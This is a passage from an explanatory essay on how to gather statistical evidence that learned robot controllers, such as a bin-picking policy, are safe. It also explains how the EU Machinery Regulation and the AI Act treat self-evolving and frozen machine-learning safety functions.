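In a simulator, engineers can skip the hours when nothing happens. Suppose the worker reaches into the bin ten times an hour. One failure per million hours is then one per 10 million reaches, so they need 30 million faultless simulated reaches. If each takes one second to simulate, the test takes 347 days on one computer or three and a half days on 100.

Butler and Finelli warned that checking whether each result is correct often takes longer than producing it. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini thought cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that the doubt was now about whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results could be trusted. If the simulator never renders the glare on an oily bracket, even 30 million runs can't show how the robot would respond to it.

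*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones to get a valid confidence interval for real performance. This works well for average success rates. But when a failure is too rare to appear in the real trials, researchers can't use those trials to check whether the simulator reproduces it.

Engineers can also search for failures by having a program vary the light and the bracket positions until the policy fails. *ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates its tests on conditions where a policy succeeds about half the time. Such a search finds faults that developers can fix, but 30 failures in 100 deliberately difficult scenes don't show how often the robot fails in use. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove the robot is safe either, because these methods usually cover a limited part of the possible failures (*Importance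 Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, 2026).

Importance sampling turns difficult tests into an estimate of the ordinary failure rate. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses it for a four-legged robot that fails in about 0.036% of runs. Ordinary sampling would take some 280,000 runs to produce 100 failures. Importance sampling instead tests the scenes where failures are likely more often than they occur in use, and gives each result a correspondingly smaller weight:

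estimated failure rate = (1/*N*) Σ *w*ᵢ*f*ᵢ,

where *f*ᵢ is 1 if run *i* failed and 0 otherwise, and *w*ᵢ is the scene's probability in use divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose glare occurs in one of every 10,000 picks, and the policy fails in 20% of those and in no others. Its true failure rate is 1 in 50,000. If engineers run 200 picks and put glare in half of them, they should see about 20 failures. They weight each failure by the real frequency of glare divided by its frequency in the test, which is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated failure rate is then 20 × 0.0002/200, or 1 in 50,000. Without the added glare, they would need about a million picks to see 20 failures.

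But the engineers have to know how common glare is. If it really occurs in one pick in 100, the failure rate is 100 times their estimate. The test scenes must also include every kind of failure, a condition that *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states formally. If dark gloves also make the policy fail and no test scene contains a dark glove, the estimate omits those failures.

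Pooling operating hours across a fleet provides evidence from real use, so it doesn't depend on a simulator. But if 99 cells handle dry brackets and one handles oily ones, the 99 provide little evidence about the other. Someone also has to notice and record the failures, and the production log may not show that a gripper swung through the place where a worker's head was a moment earlier.

### Same conditions, same controller

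All these methods assume that the tests resemble the robot's later use. Littlewood and Strigini require statistically representative test cases, and they note that tests in one environment can't be used to calculate a program's reliability in another. Even small differences matter for robots. In *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a benchmark in which a real arm moves objects between bins, changing which side the camera and the bin were on altered one policy's completion rate by 22 percentage points.

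*Physical AI* points out that robot trials may be correlated through a shared setup or operator. Fifty picks from the same bin on one afternoon are not 50 independent trials, so the 5.8% bound is too low for them. The problem is worse when single decisions are counted as trials. A policy that issues 100 actions a second makes a million decisions in under three hours, but most of them respond to nearly the same image as the previous decision.

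The controller must also stay the same. When a test reveals a fault, developers fix it, and many statistical models assume that every fix works. Littlewood and Strigini object that a fix can introduce a new fault of any severity, and that only a long faultless run afterwards can restore confidence. Successive fixes also bring smaller gains. In their data from a command-and-control system, total test time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold.

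Retraining changes all of a policy's parameters at once, so earlier faultless hours are weak evidence about the new version.

### How researchers test robot policies

Most published tests of robot policies are far too small to provide evidence about rare failures. Arkhangelskiy examined 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that they usually ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and none reported confidence intervals. The exception was a Toyota Research Institute study with 50 real and 200 simulated trials per condition. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of 113 papers on robot hands, found that only 70 reported the number of real trials behind their main result.

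| Trials | Margin of error if half succeed | Failure rate still possible if none fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 percentage points | 26% |
| 20 | ±22 | 14% |
| 50 | ±14 | 5.8% |
| 100 | ±10 | 3.0% |
| 380 | ±5 | 0.8% |

With margins this wide, small tests often can't even show which of two policies is better. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy.

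Some papers from 2026 are more careful. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) reports 25 successes in 30 attempts at assembling a gear, with an interval from 66 to 93%. *CLIFT* (2026) runs 100 real trials per task but uses only five to ten fixed layouts. Fixing the layouts makes comparisons between policies fairer, but the trials provide little evidence about other layouts. *SuperSuit* (2026) tests three versions of each policy 20 times each and reports the best result, acknowledging that this biases the results upwards. If all three versions have a true success rate of 50%, the best score will average nearly 60%.

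*Habilis-β* (2026) comes closer to factory conditions by running the robot for an hour and counting how often a person has to step in. By the rule of three, an hour without intervention is still consistent with a true rate of up to three interventions per hour.

Better statistics can reduce the number of trials needed to compare policies. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) cuts the number by up to 70% by scoring partial progress and stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient. Arkhangelskiy compares how long policies take to place each object. This method distinguished two policies with 25 runs per object, when comparing success rates could not with 30. These methods help developers choose a policy, but they can't provide evidence about a failure that occurs in none of the runs.

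Arkhangelskiy's results also suggest that, without other protection, today's policies fail dangerously far more often than once per million hours. An operator who didn't know which policy was running stopped the arm for safety in 2.0% of runs with ACT, 4.2% with π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, and 18.6% with SmolVLA. An operator's stop is not an injury, and an automatic stop might have prevented one in each case. But measuring rates this high doesn't take millions of hours of testing.

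In a March 2026 survey, Kube and colleagues assessed 324 models for industrial readiness. The best, Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 12% of the criteria. Only 3.4% of the models met any of the safety and compliance criteria, and coverage did not clearly improve over the years.

These figures describe what the papers document, which may differ from what the robots can do. The language model that did the rating marked a criterion as unmet unless the paper clearly supported it. In a check on three robot models, it agreed with human experts on 96.6% of 447 decisions. Answering "unmet" every time would have given 93%, because the experts considered only 31 criteria met. The language model missed 7 of those 31, so the true scores may be somewhat higher, though probably not high enough to change the conclusion. A low score doesn't rule out using a robot model in a cell where the scanner and protective stop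 provide the safety.

### Safety cases

Since no single kind of evidence is enough, engineers can combine several in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report from the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, recommends explicit claims because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. For the bin-picking cell, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe for sorting two kinds of dry bracket beside one worker. The table gives part of the argument.

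| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The arm stops before it reaches the worker | Failure rates of the scanner and stop circuit; stopping distances measured with the heaviest bracket and the arm fully extended | A worker who moves faster than 1.6 metres per second |
| The policy cannot block or delay the stop | Inspection of the wiring; tests in which a dummy policy always commands full speed | A later change that connects the two |
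| The policy triggers the stop at most once an hour on average | Logs from 1,000 hours of work | New parts, or a new version of the policy |
| Weak brackets do not end up in the tray for strong ones | A scale that caught all 30,000 weak brackets in a test | A new batch in which both kinds weigh the same |

The dummy policy is useful because it is likely to be worse than any real one. Since the test doesn't involve the real policy, its result still holds after retraining. A formal proof could also show, for instance, that the speed limiter never passes on a command above its limit, provided the program and the hardware match the model in the proof.

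Combining test results with a development method's track record also has limits. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all *n* previous projects. An observer who started with no opinion about the method should expect the next project to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, this leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the next system will not be reliable enough. A long test without failures increases confidence further, but they found that the improvement is not dramatic.

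Doubt about a claim can matter more than the number in it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, study how to treat such doubt mathematically. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that the scale misses at most one weak bracket in 10,000. In the worst case, the remaining 1% stands for a scale that misses every weak bracket. The chance of missing the next one is then

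0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 1%,

about 100 times the claimed rate. To do better, the engineers have to reduce the doubt, for instance by checking the scale with a known weight every morning.

Mattiuzzo and colleagues criticise this kind of argument for a different reason. They write that when assessors use catalogues of criteria for AI systems, safety is defined "primarily not by verifiable product properties, but by verifiable process criteria". An assessor can confirm that developers documented their data and reviewed their tests without learning how often the robot hits people. Mattiuzzo and colleagues want proof that the criteria are complete and reliable before regulators depend on them.

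The same criticism applies to conventional software. Standards such as IEC 61508 prescribe stricter development practices for higher safety levels. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that users of that standard still disagreed about what following those practices shows. They argue that good practice is evidence that a program has no faults, not that it fails at a particular low rate. Such evidence is therefore weaker for a learned policy, which nobody expects to be free of errors.

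Defenders of safety cases can reply that a case can include evidence about the product as well as the process used to develop it. The measured stopping distances and the 30,000 weighed brackets are evidence about the product, and an assessor can see from the table which claims they support. The criticism is much stronger if the cell relies on a network to detect which way a sharp edge points. To support the claim that the network does this correctly, the developers would need millions of hours of representative tests. Without them, they could offer little more than a description of how carefully they had trained it.

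## Learning after delivery, software updates and what the law requires

Even millions of hours of representative tests are evidence about only one version of a network, and every update or learning step creates a new version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes this problem for a coding assistant that learns while people use it. *Marktzugang von kontinuierlich lernenden KI-Systemen in der Medizin*, from the German electrical engineering association VDE, describes a similar problem in medical AI, where a system that learns continuously is hard to bring to market because it has no fixed technical state.

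### How quickly evidence goes out of date

Suppose the picking policy adjusts its parameters after every shift, and one adjustment in 1,000 introduces a dangerous fault. If *r* is the probability of a fault at each step, the chance that at least one of *k* steps introduces one is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*.

After 250 shifts this is 22%. If the policy adjusts itself every hour, it reaches 98% after 4,000 hours.

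Retesting takes much longer than retraining. If each version must run for 3,000 hours without a failure to show that it fails less than once per 1,000 hours, a maker that releases new versions weekly would need 18 robots running day and night to finish testing each one before the next is due.

Some evidence survives an update, however.

| Evidence | After the policy's parameters change |
|---|---|
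| Stopping distance, measured for the worst pose and load | Still valid if the permitted poses, loads and speeds stay the same |
| Proof about a small, separate safety module | Still valid if the module and its range of inputs stay the same |
| Proof about the policy itself | No longer valid |
| Count of faultless picks | Weak evidence about the new version |
| Rate of protective stops | Engineers have to measure it again |
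| Alarm threshold of a monitor that reads the policy's embeddings | Engineers have to calibrate it again |

Engineers who keep the protective functions separate from the policy therefore have much less work to repeat.

### Freezing, staging and limiting updates

The simplest remedy is to freeze the learned parameters *θ* before delivery. The maker can still collect images from customers' cells, retrain its own copy of the policy and release a new version after testing it. RAPS, a professional society for medical-product regulation, describes this arrangement for medical devices and calls the customer's copy "locked".

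Freezing the parameters may not be enough, because a controller can also learn through its memory. Suppose the policy writes a note after each failed pick, such as "grip oily brackets further from the edge", and reads all its notes before the next pick. Its parameters never change, but after a month it may behave quite differently from the controller engineers tested. The engineers would have to limit what the memory can hold or clear it regularly.

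A maker can also introduce an update in stages. At first the old version drives the arm while the new one only processes the same images, and engineers compare the two outputs. The new version can't hurt anyone at this stage, but engineers can't see how its errors would build on each other, because the images show the results of the old version's motions. The new version therefore has to drive a fenced-off arm next, then one ordinary cell, then the rest. Engineers should keep the old version so that they can switch back.

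If a policy has to learn in use, its developers can restrict which parameters may change. Suppose they freeze everything except the last layer, which computes the commanded velocity *a* from an embedding *e*:

*a* = *We*.

If learning changes the matrix *W* to *W*′, then for any given image the command changes by at most

‖*W*′ − *W*‖ ‖*e*‖.

Suppose the embedding always has length 1 and the developers limit ‖*W*′ − *W*‖ to 20 millimetres per second. If a verifier has proved that the tested version never commands more than 200 millimetres per second near a person, no later version within the limit can command more than 220, so nobody has to repeat the proof. The developers must measure the change from the tested version, because if they measure it from the previous day's version, 50 permitted changes of 1 millimetre per second could add up to 50 millimetres per second.

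The limit applies to the command for one image, not to the whole path. A constant difference of 20 millimetres per second in one direction moves the gripper ten centimetres off its old path during a five-second pick. By then the camera shows a different scene, and the policy may send the gripper to another bracket.

Another safeguard is to check each learning step before it takes effect. The controller computes a new *θ* but keeps using the old one until the new one passes a test. This safeguard weakens as more versions are tested. If a dangerous version has a 5% chance of passing and the controller produces 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, if the results are independent. Reusing the same test scenes makes this worse, because the controller may learn to do well on those scenes. A formal proof doesn't have this weakness, but it is practical only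 if the part that learns is small.

Makers can combine these methods by deciding beforehand which changes to allow. RAPS calls the permitted range a "pre-determined change envelope". For the bin-picking cell, it might allow retraining for new kinds of bracket up to two kilograms, but not for a new gripper or a higher speed. The envelope is also defined in advance, but it covers permitted changes to the controller rather than the controller's states.

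### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The law will soon require manufacturers to plan for such changes. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. Launer and Karrasch (2026), two lawyers at the firm Osborne Clarke, point out in their presentation *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung* that the Regulation has no transition period. Dealers may still sell machines that were already on the market under the Directive.

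The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that are foreseeable when the machine goes on the market and that arise from any "intended evolution" of its behaviour. The European Union adds in the preamble that the assessment should address planned software updates. A maker that intends to retrain the picking policy for heavier brackets must therefore include the longer stopping distance in its initial assessment, but it doesn't have to predict which bracket the retrained arm will pick first.

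Section 1.2.1 of Annex III of the Machinery Regulation sets out the essential health and safety requirements for control systems. In any machine, errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could cause one, even while the machine is learning. Manufacturers must also take particular care that no piece the machine is holding can fall or fly off. EU law therefore already prohibits an arm that throws brackets at people, even if no engineer thought to write that rule for the cell.

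Further requirements apply to control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with varying levels of autonomy. They must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". They must record data about safety-related decisions. This data must remain available for a year, and the manufacturer may have to show it to the authorities. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

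The rule on movement space sets a bound and doesn't require a list of states. Let *M* be the permitted space, *R* the set of reachable states and *p*(*s*) the space that the arm and its load occupy in state *s*. The manufacturer has to ensure that

*p*(*s*) ⊆ *M* for every *s* in *R*.

Certified limits on the arm's position can enforce this without anyone knowing which states are in *R*, as long as *M* allows for the largest load and for braking.

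A "defined task" is harder to enforce. If the task is to sort two kinds of bracket into two trays, an arm that starts sweeping the bench has plainly gone beyond it, but an arm that puts a weak bracket in the tray for strong ones is arguably still doing the task, only badly. If workers can type any order to a vision-language-action model, the manufacturer has to either restrict the orders or write a task description so broad that it excludes very little.

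The duty to keep records is manageable. Suppose a learned person detector processes ten colour images a second, at 224 by 224 pixels. Storing every image uncompressed for 4,000 hours of operation takes about 22 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary hard disks. The Regulation doesn't specifically require images, but investigators would need them to replay a wrong decision. The machine must also be able to show which safety-relevant software it is running, and a log of new versions of its safety software must remain available for five years after each upload.

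Another requirement is that a self-evolving machine should, where relevant, communicate what it is going to do and why in a way operators can understand. The bin-picking cell could shine a light on the bracket it will pick next, since the policy often computes a short sequence of motions in advance. Explaining why it chose that bracket would be much harder.

These requirements are mandatory, but if the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective, Annex III requires the manufacturer to come as close as possible.

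### When an update makes someone else the manufacturer

A factory might retrain the policy itself, without the maker's involvement. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change after delivery is a "substantial modification" if it meets three conditions:

1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. It makes new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable and strong enough.

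*Die neue Maschinen-Verordnung EU 2023/1230* (Zoder, 2026) explains that anyone who makes a substantial modification to a machine in the course of business takes on the manufacturer's duties. These duties include a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a machine meets the requirements. For example, if a factory retrains the arm to handle sheet metal and then needs a second scanner connected to the stop circuit, the factory becomes the manufacturer of the modified cell.

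The third condition leaves a gap. If the retrained policy moves towards the worker ten times as often, the risk rises, but the existing scanner may still be the right device. The change would then not count as substantial, and the factory wouldn't have to repeat the conformity assessment, although the employer would still have duties under workplace-safety law.

### Compulsory outside assessment

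Manufacturers may assess the conformity of most machines themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), a summary of the law, lists six categories that require an outside assessment. Four are conventional, such as vehicle lifts. The other two are safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, and machines with built-in systems of this kind that ensure safety functions. For those machines, only the built-in system needs outside assessment.

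The assessor is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for this work. *Regulierte Intelligenz* (Gorenflos López, 2025), a presentation for the German machine builders' association VDMA, describes the three permitted procedures. The notified body can examine a sample design, after which the manufacturer ensures that each machine matches it. It can instead approve the manufacturer's full quality-assurance system or examine a single machine. Examining a sample suits a frozen network, because every copy can be identical, but copies that learn separately in each factory soon differ from the sample and from one another.

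The bin-picking policy doesn't need this assessment, because the scanner and protective stop perform the safety functions. A neural network that decides when the arm has to stop for the worker may well need it. Mattiuzzo and colleagues make much the same distinction.

### Does "self-evolving" include frozen networks?

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". It could mean only systems that continue to learn after delivery, or any system whose behaviour came from machine learning. Most learned controllers are frozen before delivery, so the term would cover them only under the second reading.

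Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, supports the broader reading. It argues that a frozen network's behaviour evolved during training, and that the resulting complexity and unpredictability remain after learning stops. Under this reading, even a reinforcement-learning policy frozen after training would count.

Launer and Karrasch take the narrower view that a fully trained system that no longer develops is not covered. Zoder, a consultant to the Austrian metal industry's association who represented Austria in drafting the old Directive, agrees and cites recital 55 in the Regulation's preamble.

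That recital is less clear than Zoder suggests. As Gorenflos López quotes it, compulsory outside assessment should not apply to software that can neither learn nor evolve *and* is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network meets the first condition, at least after delivery, but it is doubtful that it meets the second, because nobody programmed its behaviour in the usual sense. Gorenflos López sees many gradations between conventional software and a system that keeps learning, and suggests that official guidance might settle where the boundary lies.

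The wording somewhat favours the narrower reading. "Self-evolving" most naturally describes something that changes by itself, whereas developers train a network and then stop. The Regulation also refers to evolution during a machine's life and to a learning phase. By contrast, the EU's general AI law, the AI Act of 2024, covers systems whether or not they can adapt, as Launer and Karrasch note. Mücke and Hubert (2025) treat an image detector trained once, offline, as unable to adapt after deployment. But the AI Act came a year after the Machinery Regulation, so its wording is only weak evidence of what legislators meant by the earlier term.

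The purpose of the rule favours the broader reading. A category can be put on the compulsory list partly because the methods for assessing its risks are uncertain. A frozen person detector that misses dark gloves raises that problem as much as one that learned the same mistake after delivery. However, Intertek doesn't name the research or experts behind its interpretation. It also sells assessments, so it gains from the broader reading, while machine builders gain from the narrower one.

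The table shows what each reading would mean for possible parts of the bin-picking cell.

| Learned part | Outside assessment if only continued learning counts | Outside assessment if all machine learning counts |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen picking policy | Not compulsory | Not compulsory |
| Frozen person detector, built in by the cell's manufacturer | Not compulsory | Compulsory |
| Frozen person detector, sold separately | Compulsory unless harmonised standards fully cover it | Compulsory |
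| Person detector that keeps learning | Compulsory | Compulsory |

The third row concerns devices that detect people, which are on a second list in the Regulation whether or not they use machine learning. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), a set of draft minutes, explains that manufacturers may assess products on this list themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards whose references the Commission has published for this purpose. In August 2026, none of those for machinery addressed AI. The two readings may therefore have the same result for separately sold detectors for now.

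The frozen picking policy needs no outside assessment, but the dispute also affects which rules apply to it. The rule about a "defined task and movement space" applies under the broader reading, whereas only the general requirements apply under the narrower one.

The policy that writes notes to itself is not easy to classify under either reading. Its parameters are fixed, so someone could call it fully trained, but its behaviour continues to change with experience. It probably counts as self-evolving under both readings, since the Regulation refers to behaviour and not to parameters.

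The Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an article that tracks the Commission's progress, the expert group endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, including one on protection against cyberattacks. The draft on AI-based safety functions was not among them, and in October it still lacked full approval from the group writing the guide. The Commission had planned to publish the complete guide by the end of the year.

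Even a finished chapter would not settle the question, because the guide is not binding. During a dispute about seat belts at the expert group's April meeting, member states pointed out that courts would ultimately follow the legal text. A cautious manufacturer with a safety function that was learned and then frozen may therefore want an outside assessment anyway.

### Machinery leaves the AI Act's direct regime

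The AI Act has its own requirements for "high-risk" systems. An AI system in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component or is itself the machine, and if the law requires an outside conformity assessment. Manufacturers of learned safety functions therefore expected to comply with both laws.

In July 2026 legislators changed this with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), part of a package to simplify digital rules. It moves machinery to a different section of the AI Act's first annex, so the high-risk requirements no longer apply to machines directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that legislators empower it to adopt. The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and will cover matters such as data quality, technical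 documentation, human oversight and serious incident reporting.

Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act. A system that complies with them counts as meeting the corresponding machinery requirements. This may not help much at first, because the standards are late. In September 2025, Gorenflos López expected most of them to be finished at least a year after their planned dates in the second half of 2026.

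The argument for the change is that two overlapping laws make extra work for manufacturers without making machines safer. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with workplace risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer should no longer need one assessment for its AI safety component and another for the complete machine. Launer and Karrasch's account suggests that the change saves less work than this, because even under the earlier rules a manufacturer could put everything in one set of technical documents, and the assessment followed the machinery procedure.

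In June 2026, Zoder reported that industry was also trying to postpone the outside assessment of learned safety functions by at least 24 months, because guidance and testing bodies were lacking. The July regulation does not include this delay. Manufacturers may therefore need this assessment from 20 January 2027, before either the guide's AI chapter or the detailed requirements are ready.

Trade unions have reason to object to the change. The AI Act gives duties to employers who use a high-risk system, and Gorenflos López lists several, including assigning competent people to oversee the system, keeping its logs for at least six months, and informing workers before using it at their workplace. These duties no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, and the delegated acts don't have to reflect them. The delegated acts are also unlikely to include rules on employers, because they will amend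 an annex about the design of machines. General EU workplace-safety law still requires employers to consult workers about new technology, but it has no specific rules on AI logs or oversight.

Legislators say the level of protection must stay consistent with the AI Act. EUROGIP agrees that the aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than abolish them, but adds that the result will depend on what the delegated acts contain. The same regulation postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in products to 2 August 2028, so the change doesn't delay requirements for machinery any longer than for other products.

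The dispute over "self-evolving" also affects which systems count as high-risk. Under the narrower reading, a frozen safety network wouldn't need an outside assessment, so it wouldn't be high-risk and the new requirements wouldn't apply to it. Many learned safety functions would then be exempt from both sets of rules.

### International standards and US practice

ISO and IEC have been developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to follow their report TR 5469 on AI in safety functions. They planned three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. Unlike TR 5469, it could give assessors requirements to check. But it would not automatically become a harmonised standard, so a manufacturer that followed it would still have to show separately that its machine complies with EU law.

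IEC has also been revising IEC 61508, whose second edition dates from 2010. At SIL 2 and above, that edition recommends against using AI to correct faults and against software that reconfigures itself while running. A robot's protective stop is usually rated SIL 2. The edition has no method for assessing a frozen network that detects people.

US law relies more on employers. No federal agency has to approve an industrial robot's controller before sale, and OSHA, the workplace-safety agency, has no regulation specifically for robots. It enforces general rules, such as those on machine guarding, and employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. The American version of ISO 10218 is voluntary, but inspectors can use it as evidence that an employer should have recognised a hazard.

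A factory in Ohio can install a new version of the bin-picking policy without asking an outside body, and so can one in Bavaria if the maker planned the update and the conventional scanner still protects the worker. American and European rules differ most when a network itself has to detect the worker. In the United States, an outside assessment is then optional, though a customer or insurer may insist on one. In Europe, it is compulsory if the network keeps learning and may be compulsory even if the network is frozen.
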